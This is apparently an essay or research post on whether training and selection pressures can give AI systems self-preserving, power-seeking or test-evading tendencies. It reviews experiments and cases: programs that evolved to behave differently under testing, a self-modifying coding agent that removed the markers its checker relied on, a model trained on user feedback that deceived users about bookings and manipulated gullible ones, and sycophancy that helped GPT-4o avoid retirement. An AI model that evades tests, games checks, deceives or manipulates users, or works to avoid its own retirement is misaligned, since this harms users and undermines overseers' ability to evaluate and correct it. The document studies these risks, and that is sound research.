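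Natural selection favours staying alive in most situations, because dead animals do not breed. Gradient descent reinforces habits that raise the reward, so it favours protecting the network from shutdown or change only when that raises the reward. A robot that gets points for fetching coffee may learn to avoid being switched off halfway, because it would then fetch no coffee. If its developers switch it off only between tasks, resisting shutdown would not help it fetch coffee, and training would not favour resistance for that reason. The comparison with animals therefore does not show that gradient descent will produce self-preservation.

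### Natural selection or selective breeding?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction, compare training to evolution to explain why it gives AI systems drives that nobody intended. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses the example of squirrels. Squirrels that felt a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread, although squirrels plausibly do not know that the nuts will be there to eat later. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, gradient descent likewise amplifies whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour. They compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because developers reward the behaviour they want without knowing what structures produce it.

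The example suits the narrower question of strategic search because hoarding is a way of gaining resources, but it also shows how crude the resulting strategy can be. Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden, and suggest that a squirrel that planned for winter might choose safer, more memorable hiding places. They add that beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water but ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. Turtle hatchlings fail in the same way when they crawl towards street lamps.

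A common correction is that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose the data, tasks and reward just as breeders choose which dogs to mate. They can therefore favour traits that would be useless or harmful in the wild. The correction is fair about who directs the search, but that direction does not give the search itself any understanding. A breeder can produce faster dogs even if neither the breeder nor the dogs know which changes to the heart or legs will make them faster.

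Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to the comparison for a different reason. Evolution affects what an animal learns only indirectly, through genes that help to build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain innate rewards. The brain then learns from experience, and most of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour, and each step builds on the result of the last. Pope therefore thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison.

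If Pope is right, evolution is weaker evidence about what goals trained systems will have. But even if learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, training can still find strategies that the learner doesn't understand. A dog that gets scraps whenever it sits by a certain guest will learn to sit there, even if it has no idea that the guest is soft-hearted. Gradient descent may even install more detailed strategies than evolution can, because it adjusts the system directly rather than through a genome.

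### Domestication and competition

Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with breeding in *The Selfish Machine?* as a reply to Dan Hendrycks, who had already given the main reason to doubt that developers will keep a breeder's control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction). The systems need not copy themselves, because developers reuse successful designs and data. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will then favour systems that gain influence, even if some developers are careful, because less careful rivals will overtake them.

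In one of Hendrycks's examples, one AI system is easy to turn off, and another is so closely tied into daily operations that turning it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish only in its effects and stresses that the system need not intend anything.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support a prediction of selfishness. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The result depends on whether selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight. They call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied, developed and released. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people can also breed fighting dogs or build AI weapons. Boudry and Friederich agree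 that the outcome Hendrycks fears would be likely if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power.

Boudry and Friederich do not think that market competition is enough to bring this about. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators demand it and accidents ruin reputations. Nuclear power has also become safer. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. But they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked, although some of their crops unexpectedly turned poisonous.

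Boudry and Friederich's point about Lewontin's conditions seems right, and it undermines a general argument from natural selection to selfish AI. It is a weaker answer to the example of the system that is hard to turn off. A company may choose that system because connecting it to everything is convenient, and then become more dependent on it as a result. A breeder can remove only traits that somebody notices and minds, and Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". People notice a plane crash and investigate it, but they may never investigate their gradually growing dependence on a product.

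This disagreement is mainly about selection *between* systems. Companies don't compete within a single training run, so competition affects gradient descent indirectly, by influencing which measure developers choose and how much time they spend checking what it rewards.

### How far ahead training can reward

Which strategies a process can favour depends on how much time passes before selection. Natural selection could favour hoarding because squirrels had to survive the winter before they bred again. If a breeder instead picked the heaviest squirrels every October, hoarding would be a disadvantage, because squirrels gain no weight from nuts they bury.

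Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines the incentivized episode as, roughly, the period after an action during which its consequences can affect training updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens after 1 July can affect an update, so training cannot penalize the model for ignoring the effects its actions will have in August. The incentivized episode is therefore at most six months. It is only ten minutes if developers score each task after ten minutes and nothing later affects any score.

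The incentivized episode can differ from what Carlsmith calls the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Developers may call such a unit an "episode" and give a reward at its end, but they still have to examine the algorithm or run an experiment to find out how far ahead the training pushes the model to look.

In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always giving would earn 990 points and always taking would earn 100. Yet an agent trained with ordinary policy gradient learns to take. Carlsmith, who calls his understanding of the details hazy, explains this roughly as follows. If the previous day's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 points by taking and 10 by giving. Otherwise, it gets 1 by taking and 0 by giving. Taking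 earns one more point in both cases, and the update compares only the choices available that day, without crediting the earlier choice that led to a good day. The incentivized episode is therefore a single day, however long the training lasts. Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with some other methods do learn to give.

Training can also push a model to prepare beyond the apparent episode. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so each word might seem to be an episode, yet the usual design also lets training reward calculations that the model does at one word and uses for later ones.

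Gradients therefore cannot select directly for long-run power. Suppose an action reduces an AI's reward by 1% now but would give it enormous influence two years after training ends. The action earns 0.99 while the alternative earns 1.0, so in the round-by-round version of the equation, its odds shrink by a factor of 0.99 per round and fall to a tenth of their starting value after about 229 rounds. Making the later influence a thousand times greater would not change this calculation. If the action didn't reduce current reward, the equation would leave its odds unchanged. A tendency to seek power in the distant future could survive in that case, but not because of its future success.

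Barzdukas and colleagues illustrated this indifference in an experiment that used year labels in place of real time. Their model began as a mixture of three policies, each of which answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The cutoff was 2024 for 80% of the mixture, 2025 for 15% and 2026 for 5%. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 improved the model's answers to those questions, but it still did badly on questions labelled 2026. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answered the training questions, so the reward did not favour the 2026 policy over the 2025 policy, which had started out more common.

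Predictions about the more distant future can affect training. A person might score an AI's business plan by how profitable she expects it to be in ten years, and the update then depends on her forecast. Carlsmith does not count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the actual profits never affect the reward. The foresight comes from the rater rather than from gradient descent, so if training favours long-run power in this way, the rater has represented at least part of what that power would achieve.

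When developers compare whole training runs, they add a further round of selection, which can respond to later results. Carlsmith expects most such pressures to be much weaker than gradient descent. He also allows that a model may develop long-term goals without direct pressure towards them.

Gradient descent can still favour power that is immediately useful. For example, access to a whole calendar helps an AI assistant book the current meeting, so training can reinforce the habit of asking for it. If thousands of offices then use the assistant, that habit will give it access to thousands of calendars, even though no training update was based on that total.

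## Experiments in which an outer loop finds what the learner cannot see

An outer loop around training can respond to effects that occur after the incentivized episode, so it might keep behaviour that gradient descent alone would remove. Krueger and colleagues tested this with very simple learners, some with only one adjustable parameter.

Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with recommendation. A program that predicts which news stories people will click can score higher because it predicts better or because its choices change the audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call this "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning that an algorithm's own behaviour changes the mix of cases it meets later. The shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts. It is unwelcome if the program changes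 readers' tastes when its developers wanted it to predict them.

An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if enough capacity and training would lead the learner to act on it, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner acts on it. The news program always has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers, but the incentive stays hidden if training never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's audience. The program may not pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it can't predict which stories would drive those readers away. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, which is why Krueger and colleagues chose tasks so easy that a learner would almost certainly pursue any revealed incentive.

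### A dilemma played against one's own past

The main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do badly if both defect. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting now earns the learner 1/2 more than cooperating, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it does then. Always defecting therefore earns −1/2 per step, while always cooperating earns 0.

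The learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and it gets no information about its previous move. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, which they set to count only the current step's reward. They wanted the learner to defect, because cooperating means accepting a loss now for better conditions later. A learner that ignores the future should have no reason to accept a loss now for any later benefit, including influence. Learners trained this way almost always defected, and so passed the test.

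The researchers then added population-based training, a meta-learning loop that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had introduced at the AI company DeepMind for adjusting the settings of a training run while it is under way. In the dilemma, it works like this:

1. Several learners train side by side, each in its own copy of the game, for a number of steps called the interval.
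2. The loop scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval.
3. It replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their settings.
4. It makes small random changes to the settings (here only the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates), and the next interval begins.

The reward table stayed the same, and the gradient updates still counted only the current step. Yet large populations often ended up cooperating.

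Cooperation was more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select. It was also more common in large populations, because these are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the loop to copy. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and drew each learner's starting number at random from a standard normal distribution. The most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

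Population-based training also has more control over behaviour than most meta-learning methods, because it copies the weights themselves many times in a run. Many other methods adjust only the settings, which affects the weights indirectly. Jaderberg and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the loop can select on the measure developers care about, such as translation quality, while gradient descent optimises a more convenient substitute. Selecting on a separate measure also lets the loop respond to consequences that the gradient leaves out.

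### How selection can reverse the gradient

The reward table amounts to a simple sum: 1 if the previous move was cooperative, minus 1/2 if the current move is cooperative, minus another 1/2 in every case. If a learner cooperates with a probability *p* that changes only slowly, its average reward is

*p* − *p*/2 − 1/2 = (*p* − 1)/2

The first term comes from the previous move and the second from the current one. The gradient update gives credit only to the current move, so it depends on the second term and pushes *p* down. The outer loop compares whole rewards, and the whole reward rises with *p*. When *p* goes from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, the current move lowers the average reward by 0.05, but the previous move raises it by 0.10. The loop has only a list of scores, with nothing in it about cooperation or the future, and it doesn't calculate either amount.

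Cooperation sometimes appeared even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop measures rewards for no longer than the gradient does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop then exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably receiving the benefit. This holds on average, as the formula shows, but individual scores are noisy, and a learner that has just switched from cooperating to defecting gets the highest possible score.

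Their appendix illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defection. It scores 1/2 and the others score 0, so the loop copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy scores 1/2, because the previous move in its game was cooperative, while the original defector scores −1/2. The loop copies the new defector over the old one, which changes nothing. Following the reward table further gives both defectors −1/2 and the three cooperators 0, so the loop then replaces the defectors one at a time.

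In the reverse case, a lone cooperator among defectors scores −1 on its first step, the lowest score, and the loop immediately replaces it. So in this simplified version, with learners that never act at random, an interval of one step can preserve cooperation but can't start it. With an interval of two steps, the lone cooperator has recovered to a score of 0 by the time the loop scores it, while the defectors get −1/2, so cooperation spreads.

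Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the interval, in order to separate the effect of the correlation from the effect of a longer period. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. This fits their explanation and shows that the effect doesn't depend on copying the winners.

### Cooperation without a second loop

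A learner can also fail the test with no outer loop around it. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used a version that ignored future rewards, averaged the past rewards for each action, and sometimes acted at random to explore. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect.

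But its moves come in streaks. A learner that starts defecting after a streak of cooperation earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 on each further step. It switches back when its estimate for defection falls below its estimate for cooperation. In 3 of the 5 runs the paper discusses in detail, cooperation stayed at around 80–90%. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 learners cooperated most of the time.

Krueger and colleagues started each of these learners with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the learners always ended up defecting. With it, cooperation lasted through runs of 50,000 steps, though the researchers had no proof that it would last forever.

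Economists have studied a similar effect because it could lead pricing programs to keep prices high without agreeing to. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call it "spontaneous coupling". Two Q-learning programs that explore independently can still come to change their behaviour at nearly the same time, and because each seldom tries the alternative, its mistaken estimates persist. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, such cooperation eventually breaks down if the programs keep exploring, though this can take an extremely long time when they weight future rewards heavily. Their proof concerns two separate players, so it doesn't cover one learner that plays against its own past.

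The Q-learning runs suggest that the search does not always depend on an outer loop. A training method can favour investment in the future even when its designers have set it to ignore future rewards and added no outer loop.

### Forecasts and news stories

The second test uses prediction instead of reward. At each step, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error of its guesses. The best guess for each number is therefore zero. But if the learner's guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be zero on the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

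A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number. It also removes all the error on the first number one step later, so it lowers the total error if the first number's variance is more than 0.25. The gradient always pulls the second guess back towards zero, because its calculation leaves out the guess's effect on the next step's first number. Learners trained by gradient descent alone kept their guesses low, while population-based training often produced guesses high enough to control the next target. Here the learner gives up some accuracy to make its surroundings easier to predict. That is closer than the dilemma to what worries people about recommender systems.

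Krueger and colleagues also ran 20 trials of a toy news service, with 20 learners in each. Seeing a story on a topic made readers more interested in that topic and affected how likely they were to return. Selecting the learners for accuracy changed the readership and its interests faster than ordinary training did, but only among learners that were more than 60% accurate.

### Moving learners between environments

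The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, moving each learner to the next copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates still loses reward by doing so, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. The cooperator therefore scores lower than its neighbour when the loop compares them, and selection stops favouring cooperation.

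Context swapping brought cooperation and high guesses down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both simple tests, and it stopped the Q-learners from settling into cooperation. It was less reliable in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the news simulation. The copies began with identical readers, but the readers changed differently in each copy, so a learner that had adapted to one audience kept being moved to another. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in readers that population-based training caused, and without population-based training it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable when the best behaviour differs between copies. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would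 be a problem for a real news service because real readers talk to each other.

### How strong such a loop might be

Carlsmith discusses these experiments in his work on scheming and adds an imaginary case in which a thousand agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have some advantage. But his caution that selection outside gradient descent may be much weaker applies here too.

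The dilemma is an unusually favourable setting for the outer loop. With an interval of one step, selection happens as often as gradient updates, whereas the StarCraft developers select once, after all the training. The behaviour is also very easy to find, since a learner needs only the right value of a single number. A strategy with many parts that work only together is much less likely to turn up by chance in a population. Toy systems like these can show that adding a loop may reverse what a learner does with no change to the reward, but not how often real training contains such an incentive or whether selection would find a complicated way to act on it.

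Population-based training has rarely been used in the later stages of training language models, though that may be changing. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) mostly used populations of eight learners and gave each learner four high-end processors for at least 66 hours. Their outer loop replaced a learner only if it had fallen well behind the best one.

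Their results on a set of logic puzzles suggest that an outer loop helps more when the gradient training is going badly. With well-chosen starting settings, eight independent learners averaged 75.4% late in training, and adding selection raised the average only to 77.7%. With deliberately poor starting settings, the independent learners improved and then fell back to 40.9%, while selection alone brought the average to 70.1%. Selection combined with random changes to the settings brought it to 76.4%. An outer loop can therefore make a large difference even with eight learners. But Xu and colleagues weren't looking for hidden incentives, and their set-up probably contained none of the kind in the dilemma. They scored the learners on a fixed set of puzzles, so a model's earlier answers could not make later puzzles easier.

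### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

A case from digital evolution is closer to what people would call strategy. Researchers run populations of small programs that copy themselves, with occasional random mutations, and compete for computer time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that went in unexpected directions, including one by Charles Ofria of Michigan State University.

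Ofria was studying how such digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain computing tasks, and he wanted to prevent this so that he could study their robustness to mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

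Copying rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so a faster mutant looked harmless in the test and then resumed copying quickly. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs that the organisms received in normal running. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half of the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster from then on. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during normal running and deleting any organism that would otherwise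 have outpaced its ancestors.

Nobody devised either trick, since Ofria was trying to stop the organisms from speeding up, and the organisms were short programs with no representation of a test or of a researcher. Selection required only that some mutants happened to behave differently on the test inputs and that his system deleted the ones that didn't. This case is better evidence than the dilemma for the claim that selection can produce evasion of oversight, because nobody built in the opportunity on purpose. But it is still an anecdote about one system, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such outcomes are.

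*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses Ofria's case to argue that a test can mislead even if the system being tested does no reasoning. It compares such systems to weeds that have evolved to look like crops. Farmers pull up the plants they recognise as weeds, so the weeds they mistake for the crop survive, without needing any understanding of farmers. The argument seems right from the point of view of someone relying on the test. But evasion without understanding is narrow. Ofria's first change of inputs defeated the organisms' first trick, and they needed more generations of selection to evolve another. A system that understood what a test was for could adjust to a new test on first encountering it, as some language models may already be able to do.

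*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a more controlled experiment at Google. The experiment started with more than 500,000 random programs, each 32 bytes long. Each program first took a test in which it had to work out the value of a mathematical formula for three inputs. The result set its chance of entering the main phase, where two programs ran together in shared memory and one could copy itself over the other if it had evolved the instructions to do so. A program that failed the test had a 30% chance of entering. One that passed had a chance of up to 100%, minus a penalty for each step it had used in the test.

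Programs gained nothing by copying themselves during the test, and doing so used up steps. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to tell the two phases apart. The test placed its input, a number from 0 to 15, in a particular memory slot that always held zero in the main phase. When the slot held a nonzero number, some programs stopped early and others skipped the copying routine. This worked for every input except zero. Across 800 runs, conditional stopping was more common when the penalty was heavier, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

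These programs only saved effort and, unlike Ofria's organisms, concealed nothing that the researchers were trying to remove. But the experiment shows selection turning an accidental difference between testing and normal running into a signal, and Cicala and colleagues could repeat the experiment hundreds of times. They also note that the formulas were simple and that 32 bytes limit how complicated a program can become.

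### When the changes are no longer random

In all these cases, the new variants came from chance or from gradient updates that did not depend on the eventual advantage. Some newer systems still use selection, but a language model proposes the changes. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes agents that revised their strategies over successive generations of a contest. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, while its lies became more frequent and more serious. Much of the strategic search took place in the agents' own reasoning, where they attributed earlier defeats to unconvincing lies and tried to make better ones.

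In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents rewrite their own software and kept promising versions for further changes. One experiment aimed to stop the agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a high score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on to detect tool use, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating more often when they left the code visible.

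## User feedback, A/B tests and selection in deployment

Companies choose between versions of a chatbot partly by how users react. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as the default in ChatGPT for over a year. The update made the model so sycophantic, or eager to tell people what they wanted to hear, that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

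### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

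Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes, and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on a small share of users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised people too extravagantly. The two accounts differ slightly on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI's review, some expert testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees, however, told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a sycophancy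 test, and the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test scores and good A/B results. It released HH to everyone by Friday 25 April.

Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, GG, which took about a day. GG dated from late March and was also rather sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. The company chose GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore responded to the public reaction by replacing the most sycophantic version with a milder one.

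### What each loop contributed

Gradient descent probably produced most of the flattery by reinforcing the kinds of answer that people had rated highly. A rating applies to a single answer, so this signal, as OpenAI describes it, could not reward the model for bringing someone back the next day. The A/B test could favour a model that did this, because it ran long enough to record return visits. Similarly, in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, an outer loop responded to effects that did not influence the gradient.

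In those experiments, however, the outer loop reversed the gradient's effect, whereas here both worked in the same direction. Training had already produced a version that flattered people, and the A/B test results favoured that version and gave managers a reason to overrule the testers.

No one has shown that GPT-4o represented user retention as a goal. The model could raise retention without that goal, just by flattering users. People enjoy the answers and more of them come back, so the retention figures improve and staff keep the version.

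The staff, on the other hand, certainly had retention in mind. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denied that the company aimed to hold people's attention, but confirmed that it tracked daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. In October the company set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Yet there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose flattery to reach such goals, and some staff objected to it. Staff had the goal in mind, and training produced behavior that served it without anyone needing to connect the two.

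OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the update's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback, and says the company will instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if long-term satisfaction enters the reward, the incentivized episode becomes longer, and training can favour anything that keeps people content for months, which might include dependence on the product.

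### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users.

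OpenAI kept GPT-4o for about six months after restoring it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that the model spent 641 days in ChatGPT, 451 of them as the default, before OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement two weeks earlier and pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, but that assumes 100 million daily users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

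Some people saw the campaign as a warning. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in November 2025 and hoped that it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument behind this hostility, which is that GPT-4o pleased its users so well that they fought the company's plans to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions the same concern, and describes the protest as grief over a lost attachment more than a judgement of the new model's abilities.

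GPT-4o's reprieve in August fits the description of survival through selection fairly well. OpenAI planned to withdraw the model, but its manner had made some people fond of it, and their protests kept it in use. OpenAI mentioned the model's conversational style and warmth when explaining why it brought GPT-4o back, so in Sober's terms there seems to have been selection for warmth as well as for usefulness in creative work.

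GPT-4o acquired its warm manner in training, before anyone tried to retire it. Training reinforced the warmth because people rated it highly, not because users had saved an earlier model from retirement. On Millikan's account, the function of the warmth was therefore to win approval, and the delay to the model's retirement was a useful side effect. Selection could produce a trait whose function was to prevent retirement only over a series of models, each kept or copied because users had defended the one before it.

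OpenAI may have taken a step in that direction. It wrote that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which received a warmer personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The trait therefore outlived the model, as traits in evolution outlive individuals. But developers read the complaints and decided what to copy, so this inheritance, unlike biological inheritance, depended on human understanding.

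Users may also become attached to almost any model they know well. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users similarly mourned a much later model in November 2026 and complained that its replacement was worse. If familiarity is enough to cause this attachment, the campaign for GPT-4o is weaker evidence that the model treated people in a special way.

The campaign eventually failed because OpenAI had newer models to improve and few people still used GPT-4o. Some users tried to build copies at home by training models on answers from the version OpenAI still sold to developers. In October 2026, as the company prepared to switch off the earliest developer version too, supporters were asking it to publish the retired model's weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement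 until about 190 days after it stopped being the default, but only because OpenAI chose to listen to them.

### Training on simulated user feedback

The GPT-4o case involved several changes at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in a controlled experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked to many users, who gave a thumbs up to especially good conversations and a thumbs down to especially bad ones. Training then made the liked answers more likely and the disliked ones less likely.

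The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In the first, people told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as going back to drugs, and liked answers that supported it. In the second, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who didn't see the booking tool fail. The third involved people who were undecided about doing something harmful, and the fourth involved political questions.

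Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, and playing down the risks of harmful choices. In the booking setting, it learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would drop it. The speed is surprising because the method finds new behaviour only through randomness in the model's answers, and safety training had made harmful answers rare. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method was good at detecting subtle changes that raised the reward. A slightly more encouraging answer already got slightly better ratings, so training could move towards a very harmful one in small steps.

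The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users were given background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This was the only way to earn the highest reward, since the other 98% disliked the harmful answers. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the difference, presumably because their questions contained no such background details.

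Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the lies but left the model talking people out of their trips, which is harder to spot. Similarly, Ofria's digital organisms evolved a second trick after he blocked the first.

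The trained model had to tell gullible people from others, so it was not blind to what it was doing. When Williams and colleagues had a model trained in this way write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It was often openly willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, and on rare occasions it stated a plainly harmful motive. The researchers had not trained the model on written reasoning, and they caution that this reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answers. If it does, rewarding approval can produce some understanding of how to influence a particular person, which is much less than understanding what lasting power over people would bring.

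The experiments also covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. When the researchers tried conversations of up to 10 steps, training became unstable and they saw no significant further increase in harm. The study is therefore good evidence about models pursuing immediate approval, but it doesn't show whether training would teach a model to keep users coming back for months.

### Models tuned to win an audience

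El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience instead of individual ratings. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items. For each item, the model being trained wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

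The second version usually won more often against the untrained model. Its margin above an even split ranged from almost nothing for Qwen in sales to 7.5 percentage points for Qwen on social media. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
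|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

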